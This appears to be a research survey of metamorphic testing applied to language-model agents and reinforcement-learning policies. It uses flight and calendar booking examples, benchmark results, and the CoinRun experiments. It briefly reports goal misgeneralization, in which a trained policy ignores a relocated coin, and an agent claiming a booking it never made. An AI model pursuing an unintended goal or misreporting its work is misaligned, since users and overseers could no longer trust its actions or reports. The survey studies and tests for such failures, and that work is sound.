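# Metamorphic relations over environment state for testing language-model agents

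## Agents, environment state and metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing tests software by comparing related runs of a program instead of judging one run against a known right answer. The tester changes an input in a specified way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they would be if the program were correct. Computer scientists introduced the method in 1998 with examples such as search routines and equation solvers. Others have since applied it to driving systems, language models and, recently, agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools or operating an interface. Someone testing an agent can change the request, as with any language model, but can also change the agent's environment, such as its files, records, screens or clock.

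### One run of an agent

A user asks an office assistant with access to a calendar to book a half-hour meeting with a colleague, Dana, on Tuesday afternoon. The agent's environment state is everything around it that it can read or change, which at the start includes the appointments already in both calendars, today's date and the available tools. The agent reaches that state only through an interface, which consists of the names, formats, descriptions and layout in which the state appears to it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark of how steadily agents perform under varied requests and failing tools, gives its scheduling agents four tools for checking a calendar, listing meetings, booking a meeting and cancelling a meeting.

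In one possible run, the model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then calls the tool that checks Dana's calendar and receives a list of her appointments as text. It does the same for the user's calendar. Both people are free at two o'clock, so the model calls the booking tool with that time, receives a confirmation, and writes a short reply to the user. The sequence of observations and actions is the run's trajectory. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls one attempt at a task a trial and its complete record a transcript or trajectory. The final state differs from the starting state by one calendar entry.

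A program called a goal check then reads the final state and decides whether the agent did the task. In Gupta's travel tasks, the check tests whether the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the expected passenger's name. For the meeting with Dana, it would test for a new half-hour entry on Tuesday afternoon that includes both people and doesn't overlap with another entry. The agent's closing message does not count, so an agent that announces a booking it never made fails.

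### The oracle problem and a way round it

A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct. The oracle problem is that for many programs no oracle exists, or building one takes too much work. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the method, gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. It is easy to confirm that the path follows real connections, but hard to confirm that no shorter path exists when the network is large.

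Language models make the problem worse, because a question or a writing task often has many acceptable answers. Goal checks reduce the problem for agents, but a check can still reject valid solutions that its author didn't foresee. For example, if the person who wrote the meeting task noticed only the free slot at two o'clock and wrote a check that requires it, an agent that books three o'clock, when both people are also free, wrongly fails. Anthropic reports a similar case from a real run, in which a model "failed" the evaluation as written but had found a better solution for the user.

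Metamorphic testing can reveal faults even when the correct output is unknown. Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits and nobody has a trusted table to check it against. The tester can still use the rule that sin(x) = sin(180° − x), which is called the metamorphic relation. The tester runs the program on 50° (the source run) and on 130° (the follow-up run), then compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. A match is only weak evidence that the program is correct, because a program that returned zero for every angle would also pass.

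Chen and colleagues wanted to get more use out of tests that a program had already passed. One of their examples is a solver for systems of linear equations. If the tester swaps two of the equations, the solution should stay the same. This is an invariance relation. If the tester swaps two columns of coefficients, which exchanges two unknowns, the solver should return the same numbers with those two entries exchanged. This is an equivariance relation, because the change in the input reappears in the output. The report describes a faulty solver that returned the correct solution (0, 0, 1/3) to a system of three equations. The obvious check, substituting that solution back into the equations, would not have revealed the fault. After the tester swapped the second and third equations, however, the solver reported that no solution existed.

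Metamorphic testing depends on the relation being true of every correct program. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function, so that a violation indicates a fault. A theorem can guarantee that a relation holds for the sine function, but someone has to argue that a relation holds for steering a car or reading a sentence.

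### From programs to learned models

In an early case from driving, *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks that take in camera images and output a steering angle. The networks had ranked second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Fully specifying correct steering would have meant re-creating the logic of a human driver, so *DeepTest* instead used the relation that rain, fog, blur or a change in brightness should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged.

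"Nearly" needs a number, since a car can safely steer a little to either side of any given angle. Tian and colleagues accepted a follow-up run if

(human-labeled angle − new angle)² ≤ λ × (the network's mean squared error on the original images),

where λ sets the tolerance. With λ at 5 they counted 6,339 violations across the three networks, and when they went through these by hand they judged 130 to be false alarms. The total is less informative than it looks. One network in fog accounts for 4,112 of the violations, and the choice of λ matters a great deal: in rain, raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the count from 6,133 to 63. The rule also compares the new angle with a human label and not with the angle from the source run, so DeepTest did not fully escape the need for an oracle.

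The relation used in the same study does not hold for every image change. Rotating an image by a few degrees hardly changes the correct steering angle, but rotating it by 30 degrees may change it considerably, so a network that then steers differently has not necessarily made a mistake. Tian and colleagues therefore filtered out image changes that moved the average error too far from its original level.

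*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing models. Two of its test types come from metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the sentiment score stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the score more positive. Neither type needs labeled data. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests that added an insult or other negative phrase. Microsoft's failed 7.0% and 0.8%.

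CheckList also includes edits that change the correct answer. For example, two questions about the population of England are duplicates, but not if Turkey replaces England in one of them. On a test of this kind that changed names in only one question, the language models BERT and RoBERTa failed 35.1% and 30.1% of cases, although both had exceeded human accuracy on the standard benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. An invariance test could not have exposed this fault, because a model that ignores names passes every test in which names should make no difference.

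*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest experiment with relations between texts. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them in a tool named LLMorph, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have long since surpassed. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether a statement followed from a short description. It answered "neutral" for the original wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations.

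Cho and colleagues inspected 967 of those violations by hand and confirmed 62% as real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit, which had changed the text too much or too little. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model's failure to answer a question about the "apitpul" of Chile is weak evidence of a defect. Paraphrasing requires judgment, unlike negating a number, which is exact. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related may answer "son" in one run and "successor" in the next, and both answers are acceptable.

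The test data also had correct labels, so the study could measure how closely agreement between runs tracks correctness. In roughly 27% of tests, the relation held although the source run's answer was wrong, so checking the relation alone would have missed the error. In about 11%, the relation failed although the source run's answer was right, which exposed a fault that could not be found by checking answers against the labels on the original inputs.

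Researchers began to use metamorphic testing on agents in 2026. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepTest among its forerunners and applies metamorphic relations to the reasoning of language-model agents, comparing the quality of their solutions and the coherence of their reasoning traces. These comparisons don't cover the agents' effects on their environment.

### What is different about agents

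A sentiment classifier returns a label, and two labels are either equal or not. An agent changes the state of its environment, and it can reach the same state in different ways. One assistant may check both calendars and book two o'clock. Another may book a slot that turns out to be taken, cancel it, and then book two o'clock. Their trajectories have little in common, but Dana ends up with the same meeting. Gupta therefore defines relations for agents by the equivalence of end states and ignores differences in wording or in the order of actions. The difficulty is then deciding which end states are equivalent, since even two correct bookings may differ in an identification number or a time stamp.

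Unlike the sine program, agents also vary from run to run when nothing has changed. According to Gupta, the earlier agent benchmark τ-bench showed that agents which succeed in 60% of single attempts may succeed consistently across repeated attempts in only 25% of cases. If an agent succeeds in a source run and fails in the follow-up run, the edit may have caused the failure, or the agent may have failed by chance. A single pair of runs cannot distinguish between these explanations, so testers have to repeat both runs.

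In Gupta's own experiment, agents worked on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests, and in 88.1% after edits that included paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Each condition had 160 runs, so the gap is 14 runs, which is suggestive but small for a benchmark with so few tasks. These edits changed the request, while a separate part of the experiment made tools time out, refuse calls or return incomplete data. That part tests recovery from faults more than a relation between two correct outcomes.

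Editing the environment's state allows more kinds of test than rewording the request. In the meeting task, the tester can leave the request alone and rename the booking tool or fill the calendar with last month's appointments, and the correct booking stays the same. If the tester moves the whole scenario forward by a week, the correct booking moves forward by a week too. If the tester gives Dana a dentist's appointment at two o'clock, an agent that still books two o'clock is wrong. Researchers who train game-playing programs have long varied the game worlds in a similar way. Such edits affect more of a language-model agent's run than rewording the request does, because the agent consults the environment at every step and may encounter the altered name or extra record many times.

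Chen and colleagues advised in 1998 that follow-up tests on a live system should leave its database unmodified. An agent has to modify the database to do its job, so the source run and the follow-up run each need a fresh copy of the starting state. The second oracle, however, often takes little extra work. A sound goal check written for the original meeting task can be reused as it is after an edit that should not matter, and with its dates shifted by seven days after the move to the following week. Dana's dentist appointment takes more care. A check that compares the booking with the calendar will still work unchanged, but one with two o'clock written into it will now accept the wrong booking.

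## Defining a relation over environment state

A metamorphic relation for an agent consists of an edit to the task and a rule that gives the correct final state after the edit. Gupta defines both formally but applies the definition only to edits that reword requests. The same definition can cover edits to records, tools and clocks, and one of the benchmark's travel tasks is small enough to use as an example.

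### Tasks, verifiers and pairs of maps

Gupta writes a task as

τ = (d, S₀, T, v),

where d is the description in words, S₀ the initial state, T the set of tools and v the verifier, which is another name for the goal check. In the travel task, d asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger named Bob. S₀ contains two flights, BA-200 at a price of 500 and AA-500 at 300. T includes tools for searching flights, holding a seat and confirming a booking. The agent's tool calls turn S₀ into a final state S_f, and v looks at both states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Success here means a confirmed reservation for Bob on AA-500.

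A relation is then a pair of maps (φ, ψ). The map φ rewrites the description, and ψ gives the change to expect in the final state. For most of Gupta's relations ψ is the identity, meaning that the rewritten request should lead to an equivalent final state:

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where S′_f is the final state of the follow-up run. This equation compares two verdicts, so it also holds when both runs fail. An agent that never books anything satisfies it every time, and a tester therefore has to report the success rate as well as the agreement between runs.

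All nine relation types on the list act on d alone. Even the "distractor" is an irrelevant remark in the request, not an extra flight in the table. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* also rewrites only the problem text in its eight relations, seven of which preserve the meaning and one of which alters it as a control. Yet whether a rewording preserves meaning can depend on the environment. One of Gupta's edits swaps "2024-01-15" and "tomorrow", which mean the same thing only if the agent's clock reads 14 January 2024.

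### Extending the definition to the environment

To cover such cases, let the input to a task be x = (d, S₀, T, c), where c is the date and time that the agent sees, and let φ edit any of the four. Let C(x) be the set of final states that count as correct. It has to be a set because a task may have several correct results. If both flights cost 300, for example, Bob can take either. The relation becomes

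C(φ(x)) = ψ(C(x)).

In words, applying ψ to the original task's correct outcomes gives the edited task's correct outcomes. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) uses the same form, f(g(x)) = h(f(x)), for ordinary programs. The relation is an invariance when h changes nothing.

This equation describes the task independently of any agent. The tester first establishes that it is true, then runs the agent on x and on φ(x). If each version has a goal check, the tester can judge the two runs separately. Even without these checks, the tester can compare the final state of the run on φ(x) with ψ applied to the final state of the run on x.

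Some useful relations are looser than an equation. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing programs that learned to act by trial and error, includes the example of a program that lands a spaceship. If the tester doubles the gravity, the program should use more thrust, but the relation doesn't specify how much more. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the size of the change. When a robot arm has to pick up an object and the tester moves that object by a distance Δ, the arm's new path should differ from its old one by at least αΔ and at most βΔ, where the tester chooses the constants α and β. The test compares whole paths because a check of the final state would miss collisions and dropped objects. For a booking agent, though, most differences in the path don't matter.

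A tester who edits an agent's tools needs evidence that the agent can still do everything it could do before. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, get this evidence by running the edited tools. Suppose the tester merges the tools for holding a seat and confirming a booking into one tool, with an argument that selects the action. Liu and colleagues would pair this new tool with a decoder, a program that translates each call back into the original action. They would then take a sequence of original actions that completes the task, rewrite it as calls to the new tool, execute those calls and check that the decoder recovers the same sequence.

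Where no such translation exists, a person or model has to judge whether the edit is valid. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write each edit and another to review it. The reviewer checks that the edit changes only one part of the agent's input, preserves the goal, leaves at least one way to succeed and produces a task that will run. This method covers more kinds of edit than a decoder, including false or missing instructions, but its guarantee is weaker because the reviewing model can be wrong.

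Some edits to the environment also require an edit to the request. Bob's request contains a date, so if the tester moves every flight from 5 to 12 January and leaves the request alone, no flight matches and the correct outcome is no booking. To move the whole task by a week, φ has to shift the dates in the table, the date in the request and the clock. A request for a flight "tomorrow" could stay as it is, because its meaning depends on the clock. The same applies to names. A tester who renames the airport code PAR in the table must also rename it in the request, but can rename flight AA-500 in the table alone because the request doesn't mention it.

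### Six edits to one booking

The following edits leave Bob's request as it is and change only the flight table.

| Edit to the flight table | Correct reservation for Bob | Class of relation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the rows | AA-500 | Invariance |
| Add a third flight at 700 | AA-500 | Invariance |
| Cut both prices by 100 | AA-500, with any recorded fare now 200 | Invariance, or equivariant if the reservation records the fare |
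| Rename AA-500 to QX-713 | QX-713 | Equivariant |
| Swap the two prices | BA-200 | Output-changing |
| Remove all seats from both flights | None | Output-changing |

Even under an invariance relation, the two final states differ, because the flight table has a different order or an extra row. The tester therefore compares only the relevant part, here the reservations, and the choice of that part can affect whether the relation is classed as invariant or equivariant. The benchmark's check covers only the passenger and the status, so cutting both prices doesn't change its result. If the reservation also includes the fare, the correct fare falls from 300 to 200 and the relation is equivariant.

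Renaming AA-500 gives the simplest kind of equivariant relation, because the same new name appears in the table and in the reservation. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) reserves the term "same-equivariance" for this case and uses "equivariance" for any predictable change in the output, even one that differs in kind from the change in the input. For instance, if the reservation recorded a total with 10% tax, cutting the price by 100 would lower the total by 110.

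An output-changing relation changes the environment state so that a different action is correct. After the price swap, an agent that still books AA-500 has chosen the more expensive flight. After all seats are removed, the agent should book nothing and tell the user why. But an agent that crashes at the start also books nothing, so this test is informative only for an agent that completes the booking when seats are available.

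With only two flights, these classes can be hard to tell apart. If the rows differ only in flight number and price, swapping the prices produces the same table as swapping the flight numbers, apart from row order. A tester could call the edit a renaming or a change of facts, and the correct reservation would be on BA-200 either way. If the flights also had different departure times or seat numbers, the two edits would produce different tables.

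The goal check must also change. Gupta's check hardcodes the name AA-500, so after the price swap it would accept the wrong booking, like the meeting check that hardcodes two o'clock. After the renaming, it would fail an agent that booked correctly. A better check would look up the cheapest flight with a free seat in the edited initial state and require a reservation on it, or no reservation if there is no such flight. The formal definition allows this because v receives both the initial and final states.

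Each relation also holds only under certain conditions. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that a violation may come from a relation that doesn't fit the test data rather than from a fault in the program. If both flights cost 300, a faultless agent may book a different one when the rows are reversed. If Bob had set a limit of 250, cutting both prices by 100 would make an impossible task possible. Adding a third flight changes the answer if it costs 250 but not if it costs 700.

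The tester doesn't always need to know the correct booking in advance. Zheng and colleagues note that the follow-up input may depend on the output of the source run. The tester can let the agent book a flight, then restore the initial state, remove the seats from the flight the agent chose and run the task again. The agent should book a different flight or none. This works even with a table of several hundred flights where nobody has worked out which is cheapest, but it can't show whether the original choice was right.

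### An experiment with edited requests

Gupta ran each of the benchmark's 20 tasks at three levels of editing (none, light and medium), with and without tool faults, and with two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. With two runs per setting, this came to 480 episodes for each of two models. Another 320 episodes, run to compare types of tool fault, brought the total to 1,280.

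Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% at the unedited level to 88.1% at the medium level. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gemini's rate dropped by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and by 10 with Reflexion. Its overall figures combine runs with and without tool faults. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs at each level, so two tasks that always failed after the edits would be enough to produce the whole drop.

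Gupta applied several relation types at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The light level, which produced the steepest drop, combined synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints. The medium level added three more types. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the effects of edits to the request and edits to the environment separately. They paraphrase requests in one test and change the environment's formats in another, for example by renaming tool parameters or reordering response fields. Each score is the success rate after the edits divided by the rate before them, capped at 1. This ratio can hide violations, because an edit that makes five tasks fail and another five succeed leaves the score at 1.

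### Why one failed pair proves little

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and an edit has no effect on it. The agent will pass the source run and fail the follow-up run in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse in another 16%. With 20 tasks and one pair each, the tester should expect about three pass-then-fail pairs by chance, and has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. For evidence of an effect, the tester needs many pairs, with passes turning into failures more often than the reverse.

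*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) examines small changes to the neural network that controls a robot. In a stacking task, the robot succeeded in 27 of 64 episodes both before and after a change to a single value, but 12 episodes went from failure to success and 12 from success to failure. Two runs of the same network differed in 28% of paired episodes. If about 30% of pairs differ by chance, the study's formula implies that a tester needs roughly 235 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate.

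Office and coding agents also vary from run to run. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This variation can persist even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in how a model picks its next word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

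Xu and colleagues ran each original task and each of its twelve edited versions once, and attributed any difference between an original run and an edited run to the edit. They then studied 30 pairs in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the original task and failed the edited one. These pairs come from only 13 tasks, and all edited versions of a task are compared with the same original run, so one lucky pass could produce several pairs. Luck plausibly explains some of them, since 20 of the 30 come from a benchmark on which the model passed only 28% of the original tasks.

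Testers can check programs with random behavior through statistical metamorphic testing, which compares sets of runs instead of single ones. However, *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) notes that statistical oracles cannot decide whether a single test case has passed. Testers can also use control edits, which should have no effect, to measure how much an agent's behavior varies anyway. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) did this with agents that play text games about household chores. Its control edits added an unrelated object or reordered the objects in a description. It measured the change in one agent's next-action probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The control edits produced a change of 0.21, but sampling again from the unedited input produced 0.20, so almost all of the apparent response was due to chance.

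Researchers disagree about what φ should edit. Some change names and layout, for example by renaming AA-500 or moving a button, because they think an agent should not depend on them. Others change the content around the task, such as the number of flights Bob doesn't need. A third group changes the facts that decide the right answer, such as the prices, to catch agents that ignore the environment.

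## Varied levels and symmetries in reinforcement learning

The same disagreement arose earlier in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The learned program, called a policy, takes the observable state of a game or simulator as input and returns the next action. Researchers tested policies on new game levels, worked out when two situations differ only in their labels, and moved the object the policy was supposed to reach.

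### Levels built from a seed

In 2018 researchers still commonly trained and tested policies on the same levels, so a high score could come from memory. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to distinguish memorization from skill that carries over to new levels. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, so experimenters can train on some levels and test on others.

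Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another policy on a new level in every attempt. Each policy trained for 256 million steps and then played unseen levels without further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for two network designs, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
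|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. Narrowing this gap to less than two percentage points took 16,000 training levels for the smaller network and 4,000 for the larger one. With random mazes, the gap closed only at about 128,000 training levels. A policy trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but 87.5% of new ones.

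Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Policies needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Another experiment trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels, where they moved to the next level only after solving the current one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

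These experiments test something like a metamorphic relation between averages, since a policy that has learned the game should do equally well on training levels and on new levels from the same generator. But they don't pair a level with an edited copy. A new seed changes many things at once, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them. The generator also never varies the coin's position, which is always at the right-hand end.

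### When two situations are equivalent

To compare a situation with an edited copy, a tester needs grounds for treating the two as equivalent. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, provide them for the standard mathematical model of such games. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an expected reward R(s, a). A homomorphism maps one process onto another, which may be smaller. It consists of a function f that translates states and, for each state s, a function gₛ that translates actions. Two conditions must hold for all states and actions:

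P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = the sum of P(s, a, s″) over every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

The transition condition requires a translated action to lead to the translated next state with the same probability as the original action. It uses a sum because f may merge several states into one. The reward condition requires the translated action to earn the same reward. Ravindran and Barto proved that matching state-action pairs then have the same optimal value, which is the expected total of future rewards under a best policy. A best policy for the smaller process therefore translates back into a best policy for the original.

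A process can also map onto itself, in which case the homomorphism describes a symmetry. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use the example of cart-pole, an exercise in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. Let L change the sign of all four numbers and let K exchange the two pushes. The conditions become

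P(s, a, s′) = P(L[s], K[a], L[s′]) and R(s, a) = R(L[s], K[a]).

If pushing right is best when the pole leans three degrees to the right, then pushing left is best in the mirror-image state, where the pole leans three degrees to the left. This is an equivariant relation in which φ mirrors the state and ψ swaps left and right. The conditions apply to single steps but guarantee the relation for runs of any length, so a tester can justify it by checking individual actions, without knowing the best way to balance the pole.

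The guarantee weakens quickly when the symmetry is inexact. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, acknowledge that only restricted classes of problems meet the exact conditions, and they bound the loss in value for the rest:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2)

Here Kᵣ is the largest mismatch in reward, Kₚ the largest total mismatch in transition probabilities, δ the range of the rewards, and γ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy can have a value above 100. If the rewards match exactly but the symmetry puts half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next state (Kₚ = 0.01), the bound on the loss is 99. The real loss may be much smaller, or zero, but the formula then guarantees almost nothing about a long run.

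Obstacles can cause such mismatches. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives the example of a rotated move that hits an obstacle when the original move did not. An error in one such state also spreads to the estimated values of other states. The paper proposes training two predictors of what happens next, one that assumes the symmetry and one that doesn't, and dropping the assumption where their predictions differ unusually much.

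Finding symmetries automatically is also hard. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that it is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their node labels. Van der Pol and colleagues instead have the designer specify the symmetry.

### Building the relation into a policy

Their method makes it impossible for the network to violate the chosen relation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The layer respects the symmetry if K W = W L, so that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. Van der Pol and colleagues turn any matrix into one with this property by averaging over the set G of transformations:

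S(W) = (1/|G|) × the sum of K_g⁻¹ W L_g over all g in G.

For a one-layer cart-pole policy, let w₁ be the row of weights that scores a left push and w₂ the row that scores a right push. Averaging W with its mirrored version gives the rows (w₁ − w₂)/2 and (w₂ − w₁)/2. One score is then always the negative of the other, and mirroring the state swaps them. This holds before any training, so passing a mirror test would not be evidence that the policy can balance a pole.

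The symmetric networks learned faster than ordinary ones on cart-pole, on a grid-world chase and on Pong. On Pong they also learned faster than networks trained on mirrored images, but this comparison covered only the first 15 million frames. Training typically lasts 50 to 200 million. On Breakout, the advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller.

Other researchers left the network alone and altered its training images, which is called data augmentation. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) reports gains from cropping, shifting and recoloring them. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that simply substituting altered images distorts the training objective. They keep the original images for the main objective and add two penalties:

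G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s))] and G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

In these formulas, f is the image edit, π gives the policy's action probabilities, and V is its estimate of future reward. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. G_π is the size of a violation of an invariance relation, and training reduces it directly. On new Procgen levels, policies trained with these penalties and the best edit for each game averaged 138% of the standard algorithm's score, compared with 131% without the penalties. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, about ten points.

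These penalties help only if the edit leaves the correct action unchanged. Raileanu and colleagues point out that flipping an image reverses the rewards for moving left and right. In a flipped CoinRun image, the coin is to the left, but G_π would penalize a policy for turning towards it. The flip is valid only as an equivariant relation that also swaps the left and right actions.

Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgment even when nothing is flipped. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides the information in an image into the state that matters for the task and a context that doesn't. For a self-driving car, its examples of context are the style of the buildings, the car's color and the number of people walking beside the road. The last is questionable, since a careful driver may slow down near pedestrians. The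 survey also notes that augmentation edits an image only after the simulator has drawn it. Editing the environment's state can also change what happens when the policy acts.

### Easier versions as a test oracle

Traffic can make a crash unavoidable, so a crash alone doesn't show that a driving policy made a mistake. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes work published with colleagues in 2022, identifies avoidable failures by comparing each state with an easier or harder version. State t is a relaxation of state s if any policy's successes from s can be matched from t under the same random events. If the policy under test succeeds from s but fails from t, the failure is a bug because success from t was possible. The policy may take different actions in the two runs.

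The tests covered three simulated tasks. A car had to reach the end of a two-lane highway, and removing a car ahead of it made the task easier. A spacecraft had to land on uneven ground, and lowering the ground gave it more time. A two-legged robot had to cross rough terrain, which the tester could smooth. The program π-fuzz collected varied states by taking random walks through each task. When the policy failed from a state, π-fuzz ran it from up to 500 harder versions of that state and reported a bug if the policy succeeded in one. It reused the random seed, so differences in random events could not explain differences in the results.

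In 24-hour runs on three well-trained policies, π-fuzz found an average of 73.5 bugs in the highway policy, 34.6 in the lander and 13.3 in the walker. The highway task was small enough to work out exactly which failures a policy could have avoided. There were 82.0 on average, so π-fuzz found about 90% of them. With a stricter rule, that a policy should take the same action in the easier state, it found only 38.5. For the lander and the walker, at least half of all recorded failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have been badly misleading.

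Enişer also looked for bugs by making up to 500 easier versions of each state that the policy had solved. This revealed about 16,000 more bugs on the highway and 17,000 for the lander. Many may be variants of the same weakness, since one solved state can account for hundreds of bugs.

Another version of the oracle dropped the fixed seed and estimated each state's failure rate from 30 runs. It reported a bug if any harder variant of the state had a lower estimated rate, and flagged 631.6 highway states on average, against 650.1 true bugs. With up to 500 comparisons per state, chance alone can easily produce one lower estimate, so the closeness of these figures may be misleading. The fixed-seed oracle avoids this problem.

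### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When they placed the coin at random reachable positions, the policy still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the policy kept its skills but pursued something other than the reward. Testing the policy on new levels with the coin still at the right-hand end would not have revealed the problem.

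This was an early output-changing test. The edit made a different route correct, but checking whether the character collected the coin was still a valid test of the goal. The success rate alone could still be misleading, because a character that runs right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, the policy got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline policy, run to measure how often this happens by accident, got it in 55.50%. An output-changing test therefore needs an estimate of how often the old behavior satisfies the new goal check.

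The failure also had more than one possible explanation, since the policy might have been running towards the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with another edit, which let the character pass through the wall. The character kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. That supports "move right" over "go to the wall", although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall.

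When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the policy went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a policy learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins placed only in the rightmost 20% of the level. The original failure therefore came more from ambiguity in the training levels than from a limit on what the network could learn.

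Sometimes the task doesn't determine the right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the goal was to reach a line rather than a yellow object, and training didn't distinguish the two.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The relation between harder and easier versions carries over most directly to language-model agents, because it needs no exact symmetry. If an agent finds Bob the cheapest of 200 flights, it should still find that flight after the tester deletes a hundred of the more expensive ones. But the tester needs repeated runs, because a language-model agent may not choose the same action each time it is in the same state. Enişer's policies always did, and π-fuzz could replay the random events in their environment.

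Separating training from test states is harder with language models. Cobbe and colleagues knew every level their policies had trained on. Someone testing a commercial language model usually doesn't know whether its training data included the benchmark or something similar, and developers now train some agents on deliberately varied environments. The tester can generate new flight tables, but can't plot success against the number of tables the model has seen.

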